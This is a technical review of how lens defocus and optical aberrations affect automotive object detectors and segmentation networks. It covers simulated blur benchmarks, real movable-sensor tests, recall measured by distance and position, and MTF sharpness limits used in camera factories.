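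Blurring an image with a uniform disc is an easy first test, and some evidence suggests it is useful. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, 2021) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on synthetic corruptions correlate with results on real ones. But a uniform disc applies the same blur at every distance. The 6 mm camera from the previous section, with its sensor 20 µm too far back, has 0.6 pixels of blur at 2 m and 5.8 pixels at 100 m. A six-pixel disc would be about right for a car at 100 m but ten times too wide for a pedestrian at 2 m.

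### Blur that changes with depth

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, added distance to the test. Their "near focus" and "far focus" corruptions keep one part of the scene sharp and blur the rest, in four steps:

1. Take a depth map, which gives the distance of every pixel, or estimate one with a depth model.
2. Divide the scene into layers by distance.
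3. Choose a near or far region to stay sharp, and calculate each layer's blur from its distance to that region.
4. Blur the layers and stack them, with partly transparent edges where they overlap.

This takes 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small pictures, compared with 0.54 for the uniform disc. To check realism, Kar and colleagues made 200 pictures with both their own method and the commercial effects program Adobe After Effects. They then ran a model that estimates which way each surface faces. Its errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than the correlation between After Effects and the uniform disc. Using estimated depth instead of true depth also made little difference, and the errors had a correlation of 0.79. Both checks compare software with software, so they are better evidence that the method is consistent than that it matches a real camera.

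The severities also don't correspond to particular lenses or focus errors, because Kar and colleagues aligned them with ImageNet-C using SSIM, a score of how alike two pictures look. Someone testing a known camera should instead calculate the blur in step 3 from the lens formula. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robotics, does this at every pixel and multiplies the result by a gain that the user calibrates. For a displaced sensor, the displacement formula from the previous section replaces the lens formula.

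The blur can also determine the number of layers. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* groups distances into one layer if their blur discs differ by less than a pixel. It treats objects nearer than the focus distance separately from those beyond it, because a real lens can produce different PSFs on the two sides even when the discs are equally wide. The displaced 6 mm camera would need only about six layers to cover everything from 2 m to the horizon.

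### Kernels built from wavefront errors

A disc also has the wrong shape for many lenses. A perfect lens turns the light from a point into a spherical wave that closes in on a single spot. In a real lens, parts of the wave arrive slightly early or late. Optical engineers describe this error, W, as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials:

W = λ · (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + …)

Here λ is the wavelength, each Z is a shape across the circular aperture, and each A is its strength in wavelengths. Defocus is a bowl and astigmatism a saddle. The PSF then follows from

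PSF = |F{P · exp(−2πi·W/λ)}|²

where F is the Fourier transform and P is one inside the aperture and zero outside. The defocus strength A converts to a sensor displacement of about 16N²·A·λ, so one wavelength of green light at f/1.6 corresponds to about 22 µm.

*Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) used this method to build OpticsBench. Each blur kernel starts from a wavefront whose focus differs slightly between red, green and blue light, which produces coloured fringes, and adds one of eight Zernike shapes. Pairs of similar shapes form four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-pointed blur), and a category that combines defocus with spherical aberration, in which the rim and centre of a lens focus at different distances. The eight shapes at five severities give 40 kernels, each 25 pixels square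 with three colour channels.

To make the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues adjusted the coefficients in steps of a tenth of a wavelength until each kernel matched the strength of its ImageNet-C disc as closely as possible. They judged the match by MTF50, by the area under the MTF curve, and by the appearance of two blurred test charts. Any difference in a model's accuracy between the two kinds of blur should therefore come mostly from their shape and colour.

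They tested 72 classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Average accuracy fell from 73.0% on clean pictures to 36.8% across all the kernels and severities. The accuracy of one standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on clean pictures to 54.6% at the mildest severity and 15.6% at the strongest. Accuracy can fall further on tasks that depend on small differences. Five models that Müller and colleagues adapted to tell 196 kinds of car apart fell from 88.0% to 35.2% on average, although differences in training contributed to this.

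They also tested eight object detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score, measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects, names them correctly and places boxes around them. It fell from 46.8 to 25.7. The points lost to missed objects rose from 6.0 to 14.4, and those lost to wrong names rose from 2.7 to 5.3. The points lost to badly placed boxes fell slightly, but a missed object has no box to misplace, so the fall doesn't mean that blur helps detectors place boxes.

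### Why a disc is a poor guide to other blur

Müller and colleagues ranked the classifiers by accuracy under the disc and under each OpticsBench corruption. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At severity 4, tau averaged 0.21, which means the disc ranking and an OpticsBench ranking place the same model higher in about 60% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance.

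The defocus and spherical category did no better, at 0.19, so the disc is a poor guide even to more physically realistic defocus. The disc blurs every direction and colour equally, while astigmatism and coma preserve more detail in some directions than in others, and networks differ in how well they use the remaining detail. A wide version of ResNet ranked near the top under the disc but performed poorly under astigmatism. A ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images performed well under most of the kernels, but not under coma.

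The aberration kernels predicted one another about as poorly as the disc did, so replacing the disc with any other single kernel would not solve the problem. Rankings also exaggerate small differences between models of similar accuracy. These results are compatible with Hendrycks's finding, because a disc can show roughly how much harm blur does without showing which of two good models will cope better with a particular lens.

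### Blur traced through real lenses

Aberrations rarely occur alone in practice, so Müller and colleagues built a second test, LensCorruptions, from published designs of photographic lenses. They traced rays through 718 lenses to calculate each lens's PSF in three colours and at five distances from the centre of the picture. Away from the centre, they also used three orientations.

A lens design does not specify a pixel size, so the team gave each lens a virtual sensor. They sized its pixels so that the finest pattern it could record was the one at which the lens retains 20% of the contrast. The pixels ranged from 1 to 20 µm wide, with a median of 4.7 µm. The team then sorted the lenses by average MTF50 and picked 100 at even steps of quality. They made one blurred copy of the test set for each combination of lens and position, 500 copies in all.

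Because this test requires a lot of computation, it covered only 12 of the classifiers, using 5,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Clean | 100 real lenses | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt large | 83.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| EfficientNet b3 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| ViT large | 81.9 | 69.4 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 46.4 |
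| MobileNet v3 large | 77.3 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 48.3 |

The real lenses reduced accuracy much less than OpticsBench did, and the ranking of the models changed. ViT large, a vision transformer, was the best of the 12 on OpticsBench, but several other models beat it on the real lenses. Average accuracy at the centre of the picture was 10 percentage points below accuracy on clean images, and it was another 7 points lower towards the edge. The same eight detectors fell from 47.0 to 38.6 mAP on a sample of 1,000 COCO pictures. Accuracy correlated closely with the lens's average MTF50 (0.86 for classifiers).

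The virtual sensors probably make these results milder than they would be for some car cameras. They pair a poor lens with large pixels, which hide part of its blur, whereas a car maker might use the same lens with 2.1 µm pixels. The designs are also free of assembly errors. When Müller and colleagues simulated a lens similar to those in cars, moving one element sideways by 10 µm increased astigmatism and coma.

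Neither test varies the blur with object distance. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) justifies this by arguing that depth hardly matters beyond the hyperfocal distance, which it puts at several metres for car lenses. That fits the 6 mm lens in the first section, whose hyperfocal distance is 5.4 m, but not the 16 mm lens, whose hyperfocal distance is 38 m. Even beyond the hyperfocal distance, the width of an object's blur disc can differ from the width at the horizon by up to c₀, the tolerance used to calculate that distance. If the tolerance is two pixels, this error is small for a disc 20 pixels wide but large for one three pixels wide.

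### A complete pipeline: the General Motors aperture study

In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) of General Motors combined a ray-traced lens model with scene depth to study whether changing the aperture's size or shape would help a car recognise signs and traffic lights. They modelled a 16 mm lens behind a windscreen, with a sensor of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, each 3.45 µm wide.

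They first made a black test image with a single lit pixel in each block of 51 by 51 pixels. Optical design software traced this image through the windscreen and lens for distances from 10 to 100 m in steps of 5 m, separately for red, green and blue. Each lit pixel became a small blob, which served as the PSF for that part of the image. Refraction in the windscreen also shifted the blobs slightly.

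A driving simulator supplied about 41,000 perfectly sharp pictures with labels and depth maps. For each of the 19 distance ranges, the program selected the pixels in that range and filtered each colour separately. It then combined the results into one picture and added noise. The researchers chose the amount of noise by covering the lens of a real camera and measuring its output at different levels of gain, the amplification that compensates for low light.

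Researchers compared a circular aperture at f/1.8, a plus-shaped aperture at f/2.4, and vertical and horizontal slits at f/3.4. For each aperture at each of four gain levels, they trained five small YOLOv8 detectors on different splits of the data, 80 networks in total. No two apertures differed significantly in precision at any gain, even for signs and lights no more than 23 pixels across. Noise had a clear effect only at the highest gain, 48 decibels, where precision fell for every aperture.

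Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of blur, so the study measures how much a detector can learn from slightly blurred pictures. Its null result does not show that a detector would tolerate defocus if the camera drifted out of focus after training. Müller and colleagues found that training on aberration kernels considerably improves accuracy on them, which suggests that matched training could hide much of the harm from defocus.

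The apertures also differed little in blur, if the simulated focus was sensible. With this lens and sensor focused at 18 m, a circular aperture would give a blur disc of at most 1.9 pixels at f/1.8 and one pixel at f/3.4 for objects between 10 and 100 m away. The study therefore supports choosing a cheaper lens with a narrower aperture when the maker retrains the detector for it. It can't separate the effect of aperture size from that of shape, because both changed together, and with five networks per setting it could have missed a small difference.

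### Errors that invalidate a test

**Blurring encoded pixels.** Image files store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. This gamma encoding gives more of the available values to dark tones. A lens mixes light, so a program that simulates defocus has to undo the encoding, blur the picture and encode it again. *DoF-Gaussian* (2025), a method for rendering 3D scenes, does this. The ImageNet-C code averages the stored values without undoing the encoding.

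Blurring the encoded pixel values causes the largest errors where bright and dark meet. Halfway across a blurred edge between black and white, the stored value should be 186 on a 0 to 255 scale, but this method gives 128. A white lamp one pixel wide on a black background, blurred into a disc six pixels wide, should have a value of about 56, but the method gives 9. Lamps at night therefore fade when they should grow into glowing discs. Real lamps are often brighter than the largest value the file can store, so their pixels saturate. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022), which deals mainly with motion blur, identifies saturated pixels and missing noise as further differences between real and synthetic pictures. Noise arises in the sensor, after the lens has blurred the light, so a program should add it after the blur. Otherwise the blurred pictures look unnaturally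 clean.

Synthetic blur can mishandle the edges of objects. If a sharp pedestrian stands in front of a blurred wall, a simple filter mixes the pedestrian's colours into the wall and leaves a halo. If the pedestrian is blurred instead, the outline should spread over the background, but a filter that sets each pixel's blur from that pixel's own depth can leave it sharp. Either mistake gives a detector an outline that no camera would produce.

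*Learning Lens Blur Fields* (2023) compares three ways of combining layers. The simplest cuts the picture into layers with hard masks, blurs each layer and adds them up. Around a blurred object on a sharp background, this leaves a dark band just inside the outline and a bright one just outside. The remedy is to blur each mask along with its layer, use the blurred mask as the layer's opacity, and stack the layers from back to front. Some of the background may still need filling in because the object hid it in the original photograph.

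**Starting from blurred photographs.** Blur already in a photograph hides part of the simulated blur. Adding two pixels of Gaussian blur to an image that already has three gives a total of only 3.6. As a result, a model's performance typically seems to drop very little at low severities, because the "sharp" baseline images were already blurred. Müller and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that ImageNet photographs contain some blur. Even photographs taken with a narrow aperture to serve as sharp references can be slightly out of focus, according to *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*. Measuring MTF50 on clean edges before the test reveals the problem. Computer-generated scenes avoid it but can have others. In *SOLAS*, for example, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) applied ray-traced blur to simulated fisheye views that already had the geometry of a different lens.

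Shrinking a picture after blurring it also shrinks the blur, so the model appears robust and its results vary with the original size of each photograph. For example, a ten-pixel blur disc in a photograph 1,120 pixels wide becomes a two-pixel disc when software reduces the photograph to 224 pixels. Müller and colleagues resize and crop the ImageNet pictures before they apply the blur kernels. To test a particular camera, however, the tester should blur at the sensor's full resolution and then shrink the picture exactly as the finished system does, because the lens blurs the light before any software shrinks the picture. The tester should report the blur at both sizes.

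A lopsided kernel can shift the whole image as well as blur it. Some of the original coma kernels in OpticsBench were off-centre by up to 1.7 pixels. This lowered detectors' scores at high severity because the predicted boxes no longer lined up with the labels, so Müller and colleagues centred the kernels.

Test images can use blur severities that match no real camera. For distant objects, a blur disc of diameter c corresponds to a sensor displacement of about c·N, where N is the f-number. The mildest ImageNet-C disc is six pixels wide, or 12.6 µm on a sensor with 2.1 µm pixels. At f/1.6, producing this disc requires a displacement of 20 µm, three times what a two-pixel blur limit would allow. The strongest disc requires 67 µm, more than the largest displacement that Pandey and colleagues tested. If the system halves the image's width and height before passing it to the model, both displacements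 double.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that kernels of this size exceed real blur across a whole picture, but add that less blur may degrade small objects, such as distant pedestrians, just as much. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one large object, while the pedestrian at 100 m in the previous section was only 14 pixels wide, so six pixels of blur would do far more harm there. It is safer to calculate the blur from the camera's measured focus shift. At f/1.6 with 2.1 µm pixels, displacements of 5 and 10 µm blur distant objects by only 1.5 and 3 pixels.

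## Measuring the effect on object detection

To measure how defocus affects an object detector, researchers run it on the same scenes at several focus settings and count the objects it finds at each. Early studies of blur mostly tested classifiers. In 2016, for example, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich examined how defocus and camera shake affect convolutional networks. But a classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a car's vision system will detect a pedestrian 60 m away. More recent tests use detectors and street scenes, and the most direct of them defocuses a real camera by moving its sensor.

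### A car camera with a movable sensor

For their 2025 study, Pandey and colleagues modified a current car camera so that its sensor could move relative to the lens. They arranged people, bicycles and cars in a static scene and photographed it from a series of distances between 100 m and 2 m to imitate an approaching vehicle. At each distance they used nine sensor positions from +30 to −50 µm, 10 µm apart if evenly spaced.

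They then labelled the objects in the pictures taken at 0 µm and compared these labels with the output of several pre-trained detectors, mostly convolutional networks. They calculated three scores:

- Recall, R, is the share of the objects present that the detector finds.
- Precision, P, is the share of its detections that are correct.
- F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

Precision stayed close to 1.0 in several models, so changes in F1 came mainly from recall. When precision is 1 and recall is R, F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), which falls more slowly than R. If recall drops from 0.9 to 0.5, F1 drops only from 0.95 to 0.67. Anyone judging safety should therefore look at recall itself.

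Both large and small models performed well up to 40 m. At 60 m, their results were still acceptable when defocus was low. Beyond 60 m, recall fell below 0.5, and at 100 m the models found one object or none.

### Separating blur from small image size

Those figures do not show how much of the loss was due to blur, because a distant object has a small image even in perfect focus. With the 6 mm lens and 2.1 µm pixels from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide is 36 pixels across at 40 m, 24 at 60 m and 14 at 100 m. A detector might miss the 14-pixel pedestrian even in a sharp image.

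Separating the effect of defocus from that of distance requires the recall at zero displacement for every distance, which the study's abstract does not give. The result for 60 m comes closest to separating them, since performance was acceptable at low defocus and presumably worse at high defocus. The near-total failure at 100 m might have happened without any blur.

Suppose a detector finds 45% of the objects at 80 m with the sensor in focus (0 µm), and 40% with it at −50 µm. Recall is below half at both settings, but blur accounts for only five percentage points of the loss. If the same detector's recall at 50 m falls from 90% to 50%, blur accounts for 40 points. Blur probably does the most harm at middle distances, where the detector succeeds on sharp images but has little detail to spare. Close objects have more detail than the detector needs, and it misses the most distant ones even in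 sharp images.

In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors at several levels of lens defocus on a new set of raw images, with pedestrians and cars at a range of distances up to 100 m. Raw images hold the sensor's readings before the camera's software has encoded them, which makes them suitable for simulating blur. Molloy's doctoral thesis, *An investigation into the performance and robustness of intelligent transportation system infrastructure* (2026), describes using a physically realistic model of lens blur, which suggests that the scenes were real but the defocus was simulated.

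The six detectors differed in how well they worked on blurred images. Blur affected the detection of small objects disproportionately, as expected, because the same blur disc covers more of a small object's image. A test should therefore group its results by object size as well as distance, and measure size in the pixels that the detector receives. If the software first halves the picture's width and height, the pedestrian at 100 m is only seven pixels wide.

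### Why missed objects are the usual failure

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. Blur weakens the edges and texture on which the score depends, so a real pedestrian's score can fall below the threshold, causing the detector to miss the pedestrian. Blur seldom creates detail that resembles a pedestrian, so false alarms don't increase in the same way.

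The OpticsBench results fit this explanation. Müller and colleagues found that the points lost to missed objects more than doubled, while those lost to detections on empty background fell from 4.0 to 2.2. Both changes occurred in all eight detectors, though by different amounts. The loss from missed objects rose from 4.0 to 8.8 points for Deformable DETR and from 6.8 to 19.8 for a version of Mask R-CNN.

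A detector can have high precision and still fail dangerously. If it finds three of ten pedestrians and makes no other detections, its precision is 1.

Lowering the detection threshold would recover some of the missed objects but would also cause more false alarms. The tester should choose the threshold using sharp images, as a manufacturer would, and then keep it fixed. Otherwise the test measures a detector readjusted for each level of blur.

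Average precision (AP), the score for one type of object from which mAP is calculated, may not show how blur affects a system with a fixed confidence threshold. AP takes all thresholds into account and depends on the order of the confidence scores. If blur lowered every score by the same amount, the order and the AP would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold would miss more objects. A test report should therefore include both AP and recall at the threshold the product will use.

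### Results by position in the picture

A lens is usually less sharp towards the edge of the picture, so one recall figure for the whole picture can hide a weak area. Müller, Brummel and Braun (2021), in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms*, proposed calculating recall separately at each pixel:

SRI(x, y) = (objects correctly found at that pixel) / (all labelled objects covering that pixel)

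The top line counts an object only if the pixel lies inside both the label and the detected box. The intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, must also exceed 0.5. An SRI of 0.8 means the detector found 80% of the objects that covered the pixel.

To test the index, they simulated a simple three-element lens with a focal length of 12.5 mm, an aperture of f/2.8 and 4.46 µm pixels. They calculated a PSF for every pixel and colour at seven focus settings, then applied the blur to 5,258 daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They used a Mask R-CNN detector to find cars in the blurred images, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per ten images.

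At the lens's normal focus, the index fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points compared with the original pictures, and by more towards the edge. At the strongest negative focus offset, it fell by an average of 8.2 points. Most of that loss was near the edge of the picture, where the simulated lens was also least sharp. Brummel (2021) reports the same link between local sharpness and local recall in a related master's thesis, *Performance evaluation of state-of-the-art Computer Vision Systems*, which used two other detectors on pedestrians and cars.

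These maps cover only medium-sized cars, with boxes between 32² and 96² pixels in area. In driving pictures, small boxes are mostly distant cars near the centre, so a map that mixes all sizes could show low recall there because the cars are far away. Large boxes belong to parked or nearby cars, which are easy to find and cover so much of the picture that local differences average out. A tester with enough pictures should draw a separate map for each size range. With fewer pictures, dividing the image into a centre, a middle ring and an edge gives steadier figures than a value for every pixel.

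The LensCorruptions test applies the blur from every lens position to the same pictures, so any difference in results between positions can only come from the lens. Müller and colleagues found that the average mAP of the eight detectors was 46.9 on clean pictures, 40.9 with blur from the lens centre and 35.7 with blur from near the edge.

### Why both directions of displacement need a test

Moving the sensor forwards affects detection differently from moving it back by the same amount. The table shows how many points of AP the Mask R-CNN detector lost on medium-sized cars in the 2021 study by Müller and colleagues. The study gives the focus offsets in wavelengths. These were converted to displacements and blur discs for green light, using the formulas from earlier sections.

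| Focus offset | Equivalent sensor displacement | Added blur disc | AP lost, positive offset | AP lost, negative offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 wavelengths | 34 µm | 2.8 pixels | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 wavelengths | 52 µm | 4.1 pixels | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.25 wavelengths | 86 µm | 6.9 pixels | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Each loss includes 1.5 points caused by the lens at its normal focus. Negative offsets caused larger losses than positive ones at every step. With cars of all sizes included, the losses at the two strongest offsets were 10.5 and 11.1 points, which again shows how much more defocus affects the detection of small objects.

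The directions differ because the lens focuses on a curved surface, so moving the flat sensor adds to the focus error in some places and cancels it in others. In one pair of the study's examples, a car's rear light near the centre was most blurred at the strongest positive offset, while a person near the edge was most blurred at the strongest negative one.

Suppose an f/1.6 camera with 2.1 µm pixels is in perfect focus at the centre, but the corners focus 15 µm behind the sensor. Moving the sensor 20 µm either back or forwards gives a distant object six pixels of blur at the centre, so a test that measured only the centre would find no difference between the two shifts. In the corners, the object would have only 1.5 pixels of blur if the sensor moved back, but more than ten if it moved forwards.

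Chromatic aberration gives each colour its own best focus, and astigmatism does the same for each edge direction. Molloy and colleagues cite these two faults and the curved focus surface as reasons why the relationship between blur and detection is much more complex than earlier studies had found. The direction also matters more for nearby objects than for distant ones.

Results for the two directions of sensor displacement should therefore stay separate, and any comparison should use equal displacements. In a test that runs from +30 to −50 µm, the fair comparison is between +30 and −30 µm. The test report must also state which sign means the sensor is farther from the lens.

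### Focus differences between cameras of one model

A detector usually learns from pictures taken by a few cameras, each with one fixed focus setting, but must then work with many cameras whose focus varies slightly. In *SOLAS 1.1*, Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues (2026) simulated this mismatch. They modelled two lenses, with fields of view of 100° and 150°, and traced light through each at nine focus settings that represent the range of production tolerances. They matched each lens to suitable pictures from four driving datasets, two real (KITTI and WoodScape) and two computer-generated (Virtual KITTI 2 and Parallel Domain WoodScape). They blurred only the test pictures.

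Performance fell as defocus increased, and the best detector depended on the amount of defocus. Align DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the best results at normal focus even though it was the second smallest model in the comparison. It remained robust on all four datasets at displacements of up to 20 µm in either direction. At ±100 µm, YOLOv11x beat it by 1.5% to 12.2% in mAP50:95, depending on the dataset. A manufacturer that expects small focus errors could therefore choose the wrong model by testing only at the extremes.

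The choice of score affects how these results compare with those from the movable sensor. mAP50:95 averages results over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so it falls when a box is slightly too wide as well as when the detector misses an object. A ten-point drop therefore does not mean that the detector missed ten per cent more pedestrians.

The 20 µm figure also does not apply to every camera. For a distant object, a 20 µm displacement produces six pixels of blur at f/1.6 with 2.1 µm pixels, but only 3.3 pixels at f/2 with 3 µm pixels. Converting displacements into pixels of blur makes tests on different cameras easier to compare. Measuring sharpness at each setting is better still, because it includes the effects of the lens's other faults.

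Jakab and colleagues also trained Align DETR on defocused pictures, which recovered the performance it had lost on the blurred test pictures. This is encouraging for makers who know how much the focus varies between their cameras. But the same kind of simulation produced both the training and test blur, so the benefit may be smaller when a real lens differs from the simulation.

An experiment by Müller and colleagues shows how much the match between training and test blur can matter. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on everyday photographs blurred with the OpticsBench kernels, then tested it on images blurred with those kernels and with the plain disc, which was not used in training. The table gives the mAP averaged over five severities.

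| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with OpticsBench blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| Defocus with spherical aberration | 16.6 | 25.9 |
| Plain disc | 16.6 | 19.2 |

Both kinds of blur reduced the ordinary detector's performance equally. Training on one kind barely reduced performance on clean pictures. It recovered more than nine points on that kind of blur, but less than three on disc blur. A retrained detector therefore needs to be tested on pictures from a real defocused camera before anyone relies on the improvement.

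### Real and simulated tests

Images from a camera with a movable sensor include every effect between the scene and the object detector, including noise, the colour filter over the pixels and any sharpening by the camera's software. Each object also has the right blur for its distance. But covering even a few scenes with one lens takes a lot of work.

Simulation can cover thousands of labelled pictures and any number of lenses, but it accounts only for the factors the programmer models. LensCorruptions, for instance, leaves out object distance, stray light, sensor noise and the camera's image processing. A simulation can include distance if the pictures come with depth maps, as shown by the aperture study by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, which calculated blur separately for 19 distances.

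For the original SOLAS, Jakab and colleagues compared the output of their open-source ray tracer with that of Zemax OpticStudio, the industry's usual tool, and found an average error of about 0.023. This is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but the comparison doesn't cover assembly errors in a real lens or the camera's later image processing.

In tests with a real camera, moving the sensor changes the picture's scale as well as its focus. In a simple lens with a focal length of 6 mm, moving the sensor by 50 µm changes the scale by about 0.8%, which shifts an object 1,000 pixels from the centre by eight pixels. If the label comes from the picture taken with the sensor at 0 µm and the object is 14 pixels wide, the label and a perfect detection overlap with an IoU of only 0.27, so the test counts a found object as missed. Objects near the centre hardly move. To correct the labels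 for other objects, the tester can photograph a chart at each sensor position and measure the change of scale.

The two methods work best together:

1. Photograph a test chart with the real camera at each sensor position, and measure the sharpness at the centre and the edges, in both the horizontal and the vertical direction.
2. Adjust the simulation until it produces the same sharpness at the same places.
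3. Run the detector on a large set of simulated pictures, with a fixed threshold, and split the recall by distance, object size, position and direction of displacement.
4. Photograph a smaller set of real scenes at the most important settings, and check that recall falls by a similar amount.

If the fourth step shows a larger loss than the third, the simulation is missing something that affects detection.

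### What static scenes leave out

A static scene produces no motion blur, but on the road a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s travels 5 cm during a 10 ms exposure. At a distance of 20 m, that smears the cyclist over seven pixels in the 6 mm example camera, slightly more than the blur from a 20 µm focus error. The two kinds of blur combine, and a camera that performs well with either one alone may fail with both. A shorter exposure reduces the smear but admits less light, which makes noise more visible. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) studies how to balance exposure time, image quality and the performance of vision software. A defocus test at a single exposure in good daylight covers only a small part of the range of exposure times and light levels found on the road.

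A static scene also contains few objects. If it has 20 and the detector finds 10, recall is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Taking more pictures of the same 20 objects does little to narrow it, because the clothing, poses and background stay the same. Small differences between models or sensor positions in such a test may be due to chance.

Single pictures also can't show how a failure develops over time. A moving car's camera photographs the same pedestrian many times, and a tracking program can fill in an occasional miss. If a detector missed half of all pedestrians at random in each picture, the chance of missing the same pedestrian five times in a row would be about 3%. But a focus error is the same in every picture, so the detector may miss the same pedestrian repeatedly until the car is much closer. For a moving vehicle, the distance at which the detector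 first finds an object reliably is more informative than average recall. At 50 km/h, finding a pedestrian at 40 m instead of 60 m leaves 1.4 seconds less to respond.

Filming real traffic with a sharp camera and a defocused one at the same time would capture these effects. *StreetVault*, a dataset for developing vision systems that protect privacy, was recorded this way with two synchronised cameras mounted side by side. Its defocus is meant to keep people from being recognised, so it doesn't model gradual focus drift, but the same arrangement would work with smaller focus errors. Labels from the sharp camera would need correcting before they could be used for the defocused one, because the cameras' slightly different viewpoints shift nearby objects more than distant ones.

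## Choosing a sharpness limit for a camera

A camera factory has only a few seconds to test each unit, which is too little time to run thousands of street scenes through a detector. Instead, it photographs a test chart, calculates a sharpness figure and accepts or rejects the camera. The figure usually comes from the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that a camera preserves at each level of detail. A limit on this figure catches badly focused cameras, but it is much less useful for predicting how a vision model will perform with the cameras that pass.

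### Measuring the MTF from one edge

The usual target is a straight border between a dark and a light area, tilted a few degrees from the pixel grid. Deegan, Molloy and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of image capture and processing on MTF*, call this slanted-edge method, set out in the international standard ISO 12233, the de facto standard at the end of the production line. It works in four steps:

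1. The tilted edge crosses each row of pixels at a slightly different point. At 5°, it moves sideways by one pixel every 11 rows, so those rows together sample the edge about every tenth of a pixel.
2. Software sorts the pixels by their distance from the edge and builds one finely sampled brightness profile, from dark to light.
3. It takes the difference between neighbouring values in the profile. The result is a narrow peak, which has the shape the camera would give to the image of a very thin line.
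4. A Fourier transform of this peak gives the contrast at every level of detail.

A slanted-edge measurement applies only at the edge's position in the image and in the direction across the edge, as Strolls with My Dog's *The Slanted Edge Method* explains. A nearly vertical edge therefore measures horizontal detail, so a useful chart has both nearly vertical and nearly horizontal edges at the centre and in the corners.

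The method tolerates distortion, and the size of the target in the picture doesn't affect the reading. But Deegan and colleagues warn that the camera's processing can change it. Demosaicing, which fills in the two colours that each pixel doesn't record, can remove fine detail. Sharpening adds dark and bright halos along edges, which raises the reading without recovering lost detail. According to Image Engineering's *Is image quality relevant for cameras in ADAS*, the sharpening that pleases a human viewer is counterproductive for object detection. A manufacturer that turns up the sharpening could therefore pass more cameras while making the detector worse.

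Two laboratories with nominally the same equipment can also get different sharpness readings. Wolf and colleagues point out in their 2023 windscreen paper that lighting, target distance, exposure and gain all affect the result, and that no national measurement institute can yet calibrate the measurement. A buyer should therefore compare readings with the supplier on the same cameras before adopting the supplier's limit.

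### MTF50 and half-Nyquist

A sensor's Nyquist frequency is the frequency of the finest pattern it can reproduce. Imatest's *Slanted edge vs Siemens star MTF* (2024) gives it as 0.5 cycles per pixel, so one bright and one dark stripe together cover two pixels. At half-Nyquist, 0.25 cycles per pixel, the pattern repeats every four pixels.

MTF50 gives the level of detail at which half the contrast remains, whereas a half-Nyquist limit sets the contrast that must remain at a fixed level of detail. Sahin's requirement of 50% contrast at 111 line pairs per millimetre is one such limit. Wolf and colleagues reported in 2023 that suppliers of driver-assistance cameras had recently begun to specify their products with half-Nyquist limits.

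### How well sharpness predicts performance

In *Optical Simulation & Image Quality for Automotive Semantic Segmentation*, Jakab, Herrera Vázquez and colleagues (2026) extended their SOLAS lens simulation to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the IoU calculated on the pixels of each class instead of on boxes, then averaged over the classes. The team shifted a simulated sensor and used a tool called *ARDÁN* to measure sharpness from edges in the driving scenes themselves. The table shows the results for the most robust network on each type of camera.

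| Pictures | Network | Fall in sharpness | Fall in mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Segformer | 20.5% | 0.37% |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | Segformer | 44.66% | 37.42% |
| WoodScape, fisheye | PIDNet | 53.45% | 8.55% |
| Parallel Domain WoodScape, fisheye | PIDNet | 34.46% | 7.28% |

The falls in sharpness are relative, but it is unclear from the study's abstract whether the falls in mIoU are relative or in percentage points. The difference is small for nuScenes, where Segformer's score drops from 55.21% to either 55.0% or 54.8%, but large for Virtual KITTI 2. For example, if the starting score were 80%, a relative loss of 37.42% would leave 50%, while a loss of 37.42 points would leave 43%.

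The fall in sharpness doesn't predict the fall in performance. Sharpness fell more on WoodScape than on Virtual KITTI 2, but mIoU fell much less. Differences in lenses, scenes and networks contributed to this result.

An earlier experiment on Virtual KITTI gave nearly the opposite result. In *SS-SFR*, Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian blur with standard deviations of one, two and three pixels to 2,126 of the dataset's computer-generated images. Average MTF50 fell by about half, from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, while the mAP of three detectors fell by 0.58% to 1.93% in relative terms between each detector's best and worst results. Faster R-CNN's mAP, for example, fell from 69.45 to 69.05.

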